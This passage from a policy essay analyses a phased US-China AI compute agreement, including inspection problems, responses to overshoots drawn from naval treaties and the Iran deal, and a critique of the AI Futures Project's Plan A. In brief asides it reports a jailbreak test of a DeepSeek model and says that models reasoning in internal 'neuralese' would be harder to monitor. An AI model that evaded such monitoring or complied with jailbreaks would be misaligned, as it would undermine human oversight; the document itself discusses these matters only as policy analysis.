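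However, if AI is powerful enough to make a small lead decisive, a rushed race to build it is probably also more destructive. Both countries would then lose more by starting a race, which gives them more reason to avoid one.

### Cooperation that nobody can take back

Another branch of theory explains why agreements tend to move in steps even when neither side is declining. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models two players who each gain when the other cooperates but lose something by cooperating themselves. Neither can ever lower its level of cooperation. This limits the damage a cheat can do, but it also limits retaliation, because the victim can only refuse to take the next step.

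If both sides moved to full cooperation at once, neither would have anything left to withhold, so they have to hold some cooperation back at every stage. In one of the paper's examples, the two players reach 40 percent of the ideal level in the first period, then 50, 56 and 59 percent, approaching 80 percent but never passing it. Near the ideal, another step brings the pair almost no extra benefit, while a player that skips it still avoids the full burden of taking it.

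Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as an application of their model, because complex weapons are hard to rebuild once destroyed. A convergence schedule fits the model less well, because both players in the model have the same payoffs, whereas here one country pauses while the other builds. The American pause is also easy to reverse, since companies could start installing chips again the next day. But the United States could not undo the growth in China's stock or recall chips it had already sold.

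Even so, the theory gives Washington a reason not to give China everything it wants early on. Washington can grant export licences one year at a time and stop if China shuts out inspectors. China can hold back access to provinces and factories it has not yet opened to inspectors. Both should keep some of these concessions in reserve until their compute stocks are nearly equal. After that, either country could punish the other by resuming construction, so the agreement would no longer depend on future rewards.

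Lockwood and Thomas also find that letting players undo a small part of their cooperation usually helps. It makes cheating more profitable but punishment more severe, and for small amounts the second effect is stronger. This is an argument for keeping replaced American chips in sealed storage as insurance until the stocks are equal, instead of destroying them in years 4 and 5 as the specimen schedule provides. To limit the breakout risk to China, the two governments could agree to a shrinking reserve, large enough to matter if China cheated but too small to restore the old lead.

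### Inspections that reveal too much

The commitment problem would exist even with perfect inspections, but inspections also create a separate problem. Coe and Vaynman argue that an arms agreement must let inspectors see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their government would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more openness than the inspected country can safely allow, no agreement is possible.

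Iraq is their clearest case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors because it thought the United States would use what they saw to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction convinced Washington that Iraq was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its army and air force that might have exposed weaknesses. The naval treaties avoided this problem because spies could count battleships without inspections. Together with the Cold War, these rivalries account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, so the problem is common.

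By Coe and Vaynman's criteria, compute in the United States should be easier to inspect than most weapons, while compute in China should be harder. They expect inspection to be less trouble where civilian firms own a few large sites and a free press reports on much of what happens there. American data centres mostly meet these conditions, although they hold the trained models that Chinese inspectors would most like to steal. China controls its press, and its chip factories contain the secrets that matter most to the rivalry.

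An inspector at a Huawei supplier would learn how many chips fail and which machines the factory cannot replace, and might learn where its foreign memory comes from. US officials could use this information to tighten export controls. China would therefore want a promise that inspection data would never reach the officials who write those controls, but it would have little reason to trust such a promise. It would be better to use inspectors from other countries who report only production totals, though China would still have to trust them not to reveal what else they saw.

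How strict inspections must be depends on how much hidden chips would help the side hiding them. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few extra warheads matter less. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of compute, five hidden units (900,000 H100-equivalents) would raise China's chance by 4 points at the start of the schedule but by only 1 point at equality. Under the fourth-power rule, they would make almost no difference at the start but add 5 points at equality. Inspections therefore have to become stricter over time mainly if small leads are decisive, and in that case the strictest inspections, which reveal the most, would come when the rival is nearly equal.

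### The bargaining positions

Goldstein and Salib argue that because China will not accept permanent second place, the United States must be prepared to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal. China would then have reason to sign both to gain equality and to avoid losing trade. The threat could also be useful if China later violated the agreement, because the United States could restrict trade temporarily rather than having to ignore the violation or resume the race.

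The threat may not be very credible. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) describes how the two countries imposed trade and technology restrictions on each other in 2025 and then negotiated to roll them back. By the end of that year, the Trump administration was holding off on new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. The chip rule of November 2026 shows that Washington will still tighten some controls while talks continue, but carrying out a general threat to trade would cost Americans far more.

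Anthropic argues that the United States should keep its lead. It thinks the country could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in AI capabilities by 2028 if it tightened export controls and acted against Chinese labs that train on the outputs of American models. It cites an estimate that the United States would then have about 11 times as much compute as China. Anthropic fears above all that the Chinese Communist Party would use advanced AI for repression and military advantage. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they go best when the American advantage is large.

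It also argues that a close race is bad for safety, because companies would rush out models and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Chinese labs already lag on safety. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak in a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

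Anthropic competes with these labs and gains from controls on them, so its arguments call for some caution. The argument about close races is also weaker against a convergence schedule than against letting China catch up. Under equal ceilings, neither country could respond to the other by adding chips, though their labs could still race to release better models. The argument about repression is harder to answer. A schedule that worked perfectly would give the Chinese government ten times its current compute, whatever the step size. Anyone who thinks this is worse than the risks of an unlimited race should oppose convergence. Anthropic's chief executive has since joined the call for a slower pace, so the company evidently takes both dangers seriously.

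Some supporters of export controls argue that China has no reason to sign a pause if it gets equal compute first. A convergence schedule addresses this concern because China receives the chips in stages under the agreement and loses the remaining deliveries if it leaves.

Chinese officials do not seem to have asked publicly for equal compute. The closest thing to a stated position is a complaint about American motives. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Townhall's opinion piece *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recalls a meeting in Beijing where its author brought up the nuclear cooperation between Washington and Moscow, and his Chinese counterpart replied,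 "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

These remarks are thin evidence, but they fit the view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing worries mainly about falling further behind. A government with that worry would highly value a guaranteed path to equality, but it would also doubt that the United States would ever let it reach equality.

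China's doubt is reasonable, because a six-year schedule starting in 2027 would outlast the president who signed it and his successor's first term. Either could be replaced by someone who thought the lead worth keeping. *Enemies in Agreement*, New Books Network's summary of a 2026 book by Vaynman, is more hopeful about political turnover, reporting her argument that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics can make arms control possible. That uncertainty might help the two governments sign. To keep the United States in the agreement afterwards, China would do better to still have something valuable to give when the next president takes office, such as access to its chip factories.

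## Responding when the trailing power overshoots

China is more likely than the United States to exceed a ceiling because it keeps building, though the United States has more reason to leave a convergence schedule early. An overshoot might be only a data centre that opened a month ahead of plan, or it might be the start of breakout. China could overshoot in four ways: by passing an interim ceiling too soon, by passing the common level, by gaining performance while its official count stays within the limit, or by holding chips it never declared.

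### Passing an interim ceiling early

Inspectors would find an overshoot in one of their regular counts. The harm is usually small, because a ceiling that rises by 50 percent a year soon catches up. If it rises smoothly, a country 10 percent over its ceiling is less than three months ahead of schedule, and a country 20 percent over is about five and a half months ahead. The country can correct the excess by adding no compute for that long.

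The trailing power may exceed its scheduled level for innocent reasons. A large data center may open early, or owners may run new chips alongside the old ones for a few weeks. Similarly, Russia's warhead count lawfully rose before the New START deadline while new submarines replaced old ones.

Iran's heavy water stock is an example of an open overshoot. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 130 tonnes of the liquid, which some reactors need. In February 2016, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measured 130.9 tonnes, according to the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw. A US official said that Iran had hidden nothing, and Iran shipped 20 tonnes abroad. In November the stock reached 130.1 tonnes, and within a day Iran told the agency that it planned to send 5 tonnes abroad, as IAEA (2016) reported. The agency's head, Yukiya Amano, still warned that such situations should be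 avoided to maintain international confidence, according to JURIST's *IAEA* (2016).

Amano had a point, since a country that overshoots twice in nine months is leaving itself too little margin. But Iran acted like a party that wanted to stay within the rules. A Chinese overshoot would look like an honest mistake if China reported it promptly, kept the chips at declared sites and accepted a date for correcting it. It would look like a breach if China knew about the excess and kept installing chips.

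### Momentum past the common level

Passing the common level is more serious because no later ceiling will make the excess legal. It could easily happen by accident. On the flat path from the worked example, China holds about 76 units after five years and needs 24 more to reach the common level of 100, but another year of 50 percent growth would add 38 and take it to 114. At 180,000 H100-equivalents per unit, the excess would be 2.5 million, more than China's starting stock.

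China could not stop this growth immediately. Construction takes two years, so companies would start many of the buildings for year 6 during year 4. The table shows how far China would overshoot if its stock kept growing at the same rate for a while after reaching 100.

| China's yearly growth | Excess after six more months | Excess after twelve more months |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14 units | 30 units |
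| 50% | 22 units | 50 units |
| 100% | 41 units | 100 units |

Chip factories would have the same problem, but worse. If chips last six years, China would need only about 5 units of replacement chips in year 7, roughly what it installed in year 1. Factories that had grown to supply 38 units a year would lose most of their home market at once, and their owners would press Beijing to get the ceiling raised.

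The simplest remedy is to slow growth near the end. China could add 14 units in year 6 and 10 in year 7, finishing one year late. It would probably want something in return, such as higher ceilings in the first two years, when extra chips worry the United States least.

A limit on orders would reveal the problem before the chips arrive. The second London naval treaty, which the United States, Britain and France signed in 1936, had a rule of this kind. NavWeaps' text of the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* required each government to announce its building programme early in the year, and to wait at least four months after sending the others the details of a ship before laying the keel. For compute, the rule could be that installed chips plus all chips due within a year must fit under the ceiling that applies at the end of that year. After year 5, China could then have orders for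 24 units plus replacements, and an order book of 38 would be a violation a year before the chips were running.

Limiting factory capacity would act earlier still, but China would see a cap on its chip industry as containment. Letting the factories export their surplus would be easier, although other countries' stocks would then grow. If many of the late chips came from abroad, the exporting countries could deliver fewer.

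If chips arrive too soon, the fallback is to store them in a warehouse under inspectors' seals, and China could use them later as replacements. At Nvidia's prices, 14 units would cost about $40 billion, so China would have good reason to order fewer. In an honest overshoot of the common level, the excess chips would come from orders China had declared long before, and China would put them under seal as they arrived. China would be in breach if it plugged them in and asked for a higher ceiling.

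### More performance within the count

Because the official count gives each chip model a fixed value, a country can gain performance within its ceiling by choosing chips with faster memory or writing better software. Inspectors would see this when the country's chips did more and more work while the count stayed the same. Neither practice breaks the rules, but the two governments could respond by changing the values for chips installed in future. China would breach the rules if it declared a false speed for a new chip, which inspectors could detect by testing a random sample of those chips.

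Germany did both things with warships in the 1930s. The peace treaty of 1919 had restricted it to a small navy. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build up to 35 percent of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. The Foreign Office's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) called this "a permanent and definite agreement". Germany was a trailing power with a right to build towards a ceiling, as China would be, though Germany's ceiling was only about a third of the leader's strength.

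In December 1938 Germany announced that it would put 8-inch guns on two light cruisers it was building. This turned them into heavy cruisers, making them more powerful without adding to the number of cruisers. Hansard (1939), the record of the British Parliament, shows that a later agreement allowed the change as long as Germany gave notice before the work began.

Germany told Britain that the battleship Bismarck displaced 35,000 tons, the legal maximum. Its true displacement was 41,700 tons, according to captured German records that prosecutors read out at the Nuremberg trials, reproduced on the history site PHDN (1945). The tribunal's judgment, also on PHDN, found that Germany had falsified the figures for its capital ships by 20 percent. Britain could therefore count the battleships correctly and still underestimate the fleet. Similarly, if every Chinese chip were 20 percent faster than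 declared, China would have 120 units of compute when its official count reached 100.

The Bismarck's design did respect the limit on gun size that applied when Germany signed, according to the International Maritime Museum Hamburg's *battleship bismarck sunk 80 years ago* (2021). Guns are easier to measure from outside than displacement, so a government that plans to cheat may keep to the limits that others can easily check.

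### What Britain could do about Germany

The 1935 agreement also allowed lawful increases. Germany promised to keep its submarines to 45 percent of British tonnage, but it could go up to 100 percent if it decided the situation required it. It first had to give notice and hold a "friendly discussion".

Germany gave notice on 13 December 1938 that it would increase its submarine fleet, and the two naval staffs met in Berlin on 30 December. Germany kept to its decision after the meeting but said the increase would be gradual. The only reason it gave was the general state of international affairs. When the MP A. V. Alexander asked whether the submarines could be aimed at anyone but Britain and France, a minister replied that the Admiralty could not regard the exercise of a treaty right as a threat. Britain and Germany were at war by September 1939.

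The clause gave Britain seventeen days' warning before the talks but no remedy if they failed. A compute agreement that let China exceed a ceiling after consultation should also state how the United States could respond.

In April 1939 Germany denounced the whole agreement. It complained in its memorandum (German Government, 1939) that a British policy of "encirclement" had destroyed the agreement's basis, and it ended the exchange of information about shipbuilding. His Majesty's Government (1939) replied in June that the agreement was permanent and that neither side could end it alone. The text supported the British position, but their only practical response in the reply was to cancel the forecasts of the British fleet that they had been giving Germany to help it plan its share.

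No response clause would have changed Hitler's plans. Graded penalties can influence a government that wants the agreement to survive, but if the government is preparing to fight, the leading power needs to detect the overshoot early and be able to resume building compute.

### Undeclared chips

Hidden chips would rarely show up in an ordinary count. Scher and colleagues propose looking for them by combining supply records, power consumption, intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to work well and could also reveal secret chip production.

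Beijing might not know about every chip. A company that had bought smuggled servers might hide them from the Chinese authorities, and a university might record a cluster under the wrong owner. If companies moved chips abroad before the count, that would not necessarily be a breach, but it would raise a question about the counting rules, as it did when the Soviet Union moved weapons beyond the Urals. Altered serial numbers, a disguised building or officials who turned inspectors away would be much stronger evidence of intent to cheat. The most useful test is whether the government, once it learns of the chips, declares them and helps to trace the seller. If it does, the agreement has probably worked.

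### Letting the other parties build more

According to the text on NavWeaps, Article 21 of the 1930 London treaty let a party increase its own tonnage if it thought that building by a country outside the treaty's limits threatened its security. It first had to tell the other parties how much it would add and why, and they could then make a proportionate increase in the same type of ship. No other party had to agree that the threat was real, and the article required no waiting period and set no maximum increase.

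Letting one power exceed its limit by the same percentage as the other works reasonably well when the relative sizes of their fleets are meant to stay fixed, but badly during convergence. Suppose China holds 25 units at the end of year 2, 11 percent above its ceiling of 22.5. If the United States could also exceed its limit by 11 percent, it would add 11 units, whereas matching China's excess unit for unit would add only 2.5. Similarly, if Europe or the Gulf states built quickly and both powers increased their fleets by the same percentage in response, the gap between the United States and China would widen when it was supposed to shrink.

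The 1936 treaty had a more careful clause. If an outsider exceeded the limits on ship size, a party could do so too, but it first had to consult the others for up to three months to keep the departure small. Japan, which had not signed, was refusing by early 1938 to give any information about its battleships, and the other governments suspected it was building ships of more than 35,000 tons.

Hull (1938), the American secretary of state, admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom* that there was no "completely convincing evidence" of an oversized Japanese ship, but argued that Japan's refusal to give information itself affected American security. The French government had not been able to establish the facts with certainty either, according to a telegram that the US State Department published. The suspicion was correct, as Japan had begun building the Yamato,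 a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, four months before Hull wrote.

On 30 June 1938 the United States, Britain and France raised the battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. Hansard (1938) records that Britain had wanted a lower figure and said it would build nothing over 40,000 tons for the time being. US Secretary of State Cordell Hull had wanted no upper limit, so the consultation restrained the response. But another entry in Hansard (1938) records a minister telling Parliament a few days later that Japan had given no assurances during the talks.

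Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain the same day. The Bismarck, still under construction, now fell within the limit at 41,700 tons, though its declared size was still false. The higher limit was meant as a response to Japan, but it also helped Germany, which was cheating. So if China exceeded the common level, the United States should get a temporary right to match the excess, and the common level should not change.

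The 1938 case also supports treating secrecy itself as a violation. If the United States could respond only after proving how many chips China was hiding, China would gain by shutting out inspectors.

### The automatic return of sanctions on Iran

Under the 2015 deal with Iran, the United Nations Security Council lifted its sanctions but set them to return automatically if Iran did not comply. Any participant could report significant non-performance, and the sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could normally protect Iran with a veto, but under this rule a veto could only block the vote to keep the sanctions lifted.

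France, Germany and Britain started the process of restoring UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief got four votes in favour and nine against, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

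The legal mechanism worked on time, but countries still disagreed about whether the sanctions were valid. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records that Russia declared "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", and that Iran's foreign minister called the move null and void. Although the sanctions took effect automatically, monitoring them still required the Council's approval. A year later the sanctions were still in force, but the Council had never approved the members of the expert panel that was supposed to monitor them, and Russia and China vetoed the panel's extension, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

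France told the Council that Iran had stopped carrying out its commitments in 2019 and had since exceeded every limit in the deal. Yet the process did not begin until 2025, less than two months before the right to use it expired. China blamed the United States, which had left the deal in 2018, for depriving Iran of the deal's benefits. Even an automatic penalty depends on someone deciding to trigger it, which is harder when the accuser has also broken the agreement.

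The penalty may even have reduced what outsiders could see. Iran had signed an access agreement with the IAEA in early September but moved to suspend it after the sanctions came back, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The sanctions were not the main cause of the lost visibility, since inspectors had already been unable to verify Iran's enriched uranium after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. But a compute penalty that led China to expel inspectors could easily do more harm than the violation it punished.

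China would probably reject a clause that let Washington punish it on an accusation alone. It might accept a penalty triggered by something both governments could see, such as locked doors at a declared site. The penalty should also not depend on third countries. Washington could stop issuing export licences for chips the next day, whereas broad sanctions on an economy of China's size would require many governments to cooperate.

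### Comparing the responses

| Response | Speed | Can the parties reverse it? | Risk of a new race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional increase | Weeks with stored chips, months with new ones | With difficulty, once companies depend on the chips | High |
| Halt to the next stage | Immediate | Yes, by raising the ceiling | Low |
| Compensating cuts | Weeks, if the violator cooperates | Yes for sealed chips, no for destroyed ones | Low |
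| Automatic penalties | 30 days for Iran, once someone acts | Only by agreement, unless they expire on a set date | Moderate, and high if inspections end |

Halting the next stage is the best first response to an early overshoot, because it gives China time to get back on schedule and doesn't require the United States to build anything. It doesn't work after the last stage, when there is no higher ceiling to withhold.

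Compensating cuts are better for hidden chips. If a country only had to give up the chips that inspectors found, hiding them would cost it little. Suppose inspectors find a fraction p of hidden chips, and for each one found the country must remove that chip and another m declared chips. On average, hiding a chip gains the country (1 − p) and costs it p × m. Cheating stops paying when

**m = (1 − p) / p**

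If inspectors find half of the hidden chips, it is enough for the country to remove one extra chip for each one found. If they find only a quarter, it must remove three extra for each one found. The rule should apply only to chips inspectors find, because penalizing late declarations would discourage honesty. The rule also needs the violator's cooperation, so export licences are useful as a second step.

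A proportional increase is the least attractive of the four responses. It adds chips to the world total and gives American companies an incentive to find Chinese violations. Some right to match an excess is still necessary, because otherwise a country could refuse every penalty and keep what it had gained.

### Whether the leading power could rebuild in time

On the flat path, the United States would still have 100 units when China reached the common level, and would only need to match whatever China added beyond that level. The shrinking path is riskier because both countries end at 60. Suppose China then breaks out while the United States stays at 60. The table shows how long China would need to gain various leads, and its chance of winning a race with each lead under the proportional and fourth-power rules used earlier.

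| Chinese lead | Time at 50% growth | Time at 100% growth | Chance, proportional | Chance, fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.6 months | 3.9 months | 56% | 71% |
| 50% | 12 months | 7 months | 60% | 84% |
| 100% | 20.5 months | 12 months | 67% | 94% |

Returning from 60 to 100 units would require 7.2 million H100-equivalents, or less than four months of Nvidia's output in 2026. That underestimates the time needed if the pause lasts for years, since chipmakers with fewer orders may close production lines. Buildings and electricity could take longer to replace than chips. If owners had sold their power contracts or filled the buildings with other machines, the United States might have to wait up to two years for new sites.

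A sealed reserve would cover much of the delay. With 15 units in storage, the United States could go from 60 to 75 and match the first six and a half months of a Chinese breakout at 50 percent growth a year, slightly longer than the six months between counts. At 100 percent growth, the same reserve would last less than four months, so it would be too small unless inspectors or intelligence agencies noticed the buildup between counts.

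The reserve would also need powered space. If its chips were as efficient as B200s, 15 units would draw about 1.2 gigawatts without cooling, which is nearly two-thirds of the power capacity serving OpenAI. Keeping that much electricity available for years would be expensive, though companies could use it for ordinary servers they agreed to switch off in an emergency.

China would reasonably ask for a reserve of the same size. Equal reserves would cancel out if both sides opened them together, but they would still make a surprise attempt less rewarding because the other side could respond within weeks.

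AI companies with paying customers would need less encouragement to rebuild than Congress did in the 1930s. The United States could probably rebuild in time if it learned of a breakout within about six months and had kept chips and power in reserve. Without that reserve, it would take a much larger risk on the shrinking path than on the flat one.

### A graded response

The following responses are illustrative. They apply to both countries, so an American company that expanded during the pause would trigger them too.

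| What inspectors find | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent over an interim ceiling, promptly reported | The country adds no chips until the ceiling catches up | After three months, treat it as a larger excess |
| More than 2 percent over an interim ceiling | The country seals the excess, and its next increase waits | After three months, the other side suspends chip exports |
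| Any excess over the common level | The country seals the excess within 30 days | After three months, the other side may match the excess from its reserve |
| Lawful gains in performance | The governments revise the values for chips installed from the next year | No penalty |
| False performance figures | Inspectors recount every chip of that model and treat the difference as undeclared | As for undeclared chips |
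| Undeclared chips, up to 1 percent of the common level | The country removes them and an equal number of declared chips | After three months, the other side suspends chip exports |
| More undeclared chips than that | The same removal, and no increase for a year | After three months, the other side may match the hidden stock unit for unit |
| Refusal to admit inspectors | Increases and chip exports stop after 14 days | After 60 days, the other side may resume building |

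The 2 percent margin is about what one large building adds to China's stock today. Every penalty except the last keeps the limits in place, and a country under penalty would still have to admit inspectors. The table does not include destroying data centres, which a nuclear-armed government could treat as an act of war.

Matching hidden chips requires an estimate of how many there are, and the two governments would disagree about it. They could let the inspectors give a range and allow matching only up to its lower end. If a country refused the inspectors entry, the other side could match up to the upper end instead. China would then usually do better by letting them in.

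## Checking a published plan against these steps: Plan A of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a forum post, lists its six authors: Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. The plan is a year-by-year story up to 2040, which the project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) from 2030 to 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so", not a single year.

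Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal at the most basic level. Like a convergence schedule, Plan A starts with the United States far ahead and lets China catch up under inspection. But it slows software progress and lets the number of chips grow enormously, while a convergence schedule limits only chips.

### What the two governments would agree

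*Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, is the fullest short description of the plan. The blogger supports the plan and wrote some of its text. Under the plan, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They would then find the existing chips and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres, called whitesites, where each country's auditors could check what the other is doing. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop.

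Companies keep training and selling AI models, but only up to a capability ceiling. Both countries raise the ceiling together and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at about the level of the most brilliant people and spend years using models at that level for safety research. They go further only when they are very confident that the AI systems are safe, which happens around 2040 in the story.

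Under what the plan calls total research transparency, companies also have to publish their training code and algorithms, but they keep the trained models secure. Regulators and outside researchers in every country could then see what is being developed, and Chinese companies could copy American methods.

### A smaller share of a much larger total

*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the research organisation Forethought, gives the division of the world's compute. Before the deal, the United States has 80 percent, China 8 percent and all other countries 12 percent. In 2040, the shares are 35, 20 and 45 percent. The American lead over China shrinks from 10 to 1 (as in the worked example) to 1.75 to 1.

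Forethought also quotes the plan's own figures for growth. The world's compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by somewhere between 26 and 100 percent a year until 2040. Over the decade it grows roughly 10,000-fold, though the range for the later years allows anything from 2,500-fold to 40,000-fold. This table uses the middle figure and gives the United States 100 units at the start:

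| | Stock before the deal | Stock in 2040 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | about 440,000 | 4,400-fold |
| China | 10 | 250,000 | 25,000-fold |
| Other countries | 15 | about 560,000 | 37,500-fold |
| World | 125 | 1,250,000 | 10,000-fold |

Under Plan A, the United States never pauses its buildup. Its share falls by more than half because everyone else builds faster, but its lead over China grows from 90 units to almost 190,000. Until 2034, the world's compute would grow faster than its recent rate of about 2.6-fold a year.

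American companies would find this much easier to accept than a pause. China would also get very fast growth, but no right to equality. If Beijing rejects permanent second place on principle, a ratio of 1.75 to 1 would not satisfy it, though it is a far better offer than 10 to 1.

Other countries gain the most, with their share almost quadrupling. In their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Cox say that one of the plan's aims is to keep power from ending up in a few hands. A convergence schedule between two countries has no such aim, and third countries matter to it mainly because chips there might go uncounted.

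The opening ratio is uncertain as well. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that by about 2031 China will own around 15 percent of the world's compute and the United States a little under 70 percent, a US-to-China ratio of roughly 4.6 to 1. A deal signed then would start with a much smaller gap to close.

### The unit and the opening count

Plan A uses H100-equivalents both to measure chips and to limit what they do. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, the plan would allow at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to answer consumers' requests without storing them. Another 100 million could offer a weaker version of this privacy, and up to 100 billion could run with no promise of privacy. The last figure is about 5,000 times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the AI compute in the world today.

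To establish the baseline, countries declare their compute, and investigators look for large data centres and trace the remaining chips through manufacturers' customer records. Plan A estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were under audit.

That conclusion may be too generous. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an article by one of the plan's authors, cites a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could secretly divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute. If China owns 8 percent of the world's compute, that would be about 6 percent of its own stock. This is still smaller than the 20 percent undercount considered earlier, and much smaller than the current uncertainty about Chinese compute.

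The article concedes that as the world's total compute grows, inspectors have to account for a larger percentage of it to rule out a hidden project of a given size. To rule out a hidden stock equal to 0.5 percent of the world's compute at the start, they would have to account for all but one part in two million of the total in 2040. On the flat convergence path, where the combined total less than doubles, they could miss a little over 0.25 percent.

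### What opens the next stage

hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the order of the first steps. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world then stops training new models while the governments negotiate. Training resumes once the transparency rules are in place. This sequence resembles the counting stage of the specimen schedule, although Plan A stops training runs and the specimen schedule stops American construction.

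The later stages begin when the two governments agree that it is safe to raise the capability ceiling. The dates in Plan A's story are imagined and do not bind anyone. If the governments disagree, the existing ceiling presumably stays, which favours the government that is happier with it.

### Mutual destruction of data centres

The specimen schedule sets small penalties for small violations, whereas Plan A relies on a much larger threat, which it calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, near China, and China builds its own in Canada, near the United States. According to Forethought, American chips also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working, and Chinese chips need them from the United States. If either country detected a breach, it could therefore shut down or destroy the other's compute.

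In the article, the co-author expects the owner of a data centre to destroy its own chips. The United States could not defend a data centre in Mongolia against China, but it could wreck the chips before Chinese troops arrived. The co-author thinks sites further from the rival would be more dangerous, because the two countries might fight over them or the owner might succeed in keeping them. The arrangement is ingenious, but it requires Mongolia and Canada to accept a very large military risk.

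Both countries would also keep some chips in cold storage, out of reach of the destruction. According to Forethought, these reserves keep the old proportions of 80, 8 and 12 percent. After a collapse, the United States would again have ten times China's compute, however much China had gained under the deal. This does much to solve the leading power's commitment problem, because waiting no longer weakens its fallback position. The sealed reserve in a convergence schedule is meant to be too small to restore the old lead, so it gives the United States much less protection.

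That protection depends on someone destroying the active data centres. If they survived, the reserves would hardly matter, because an American reserve equal to the country's whole stock before the deal would be 100 units, compared with 250,000 units in China.

### How accumulated compute could speed up a collapse

Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder near a fire, the fire being an intelligence explosion in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that ten times as much compute would make a software-driven intelligence explosion about five times faster. The world would have 100 times as much compute by 2033, so an explosion that began then would run 25 times faster than it would without the extra chips. One that began in 2040 would run about 600 times faster, and what would have taken a year might take less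 than a day.

The same rule can be applied to one country at a time. The next table assumes that an intelligence explosion would take a year with the American stock at the start, and that a government uses all of its country's chips:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 year | 5 years |
| Convergence schedule, both at 60 units | 17 months | 17 months |
| Convergence schedule, both at 100 units | 1 year | 1 year |
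| Plan A in 2040 | about 1 day | about 1.5 days |

The exact times are unreliable because the rule may not hold over a 10,000-fold increase and better algorithms would shorten all of them, but the difference between days and months is still large enough to matter. A convergence schedule lets a second country race quickly without making the first country any faster. Under Plan A, a government could respond too late if it took a weekend to confirm a breach.

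Chips are only part of the danger. Researchers would keep publishing methods that the governments then banned as unsafe, and a country that broke the deal could adopt all of them at once. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to try this, and Forethought worries that each would be tempted to move first for fear that another was about to.

This matters less if an uncontrolled race would almost certainly end in disaster anyway, because a faster race would hardly be worse. Forethought contrasts this with a world in which the risk of extinction was 10 percent and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion. In that world, building 10,000 times as much compute could create the danger that the plan is supposed to prevent.

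### The authors' case for building more chips

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* accepts that extra compute could leave the world worse off than no slowdown would if the deal failed. It still favors building the extra compute, mainly because a slowdown is useful only if it produces enough safety research. Capable AI models could do much of that research, but developing them requires an agreement that allows some AI progress.

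Algorithmic progress also leaks to covert projects more easily than progress from compute. The article's estimates imply that under full transparency, covert projects could use about two-thirds of the progress that came from algorithms and data, but only a tenth of the progress that came from training compute. If half the progress came from each, about 38 percent of the total would leak.

More compute would also let companies choose safer but less efficient designs. Many current models reason in written steps that people can read and check. A model that reasons in internal numbers, which Plan A calls neuralese, might be more efficient but would be harder to monitor. With plenty of chips, the governments could ban neuralese and reach the same level of ability with larger models whose reasoning people can read. This is the best argument for Plan A over a simple cap on chips, and Forethought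 agrees that the benefit is large.

The author puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent under a well-executed ten-year Plan A, 50 percent under a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh compute caps with no exceptions for safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of harsh caps from the effect of denying safety research an exception, and a government could cap compute while reserving some of it for safety work.

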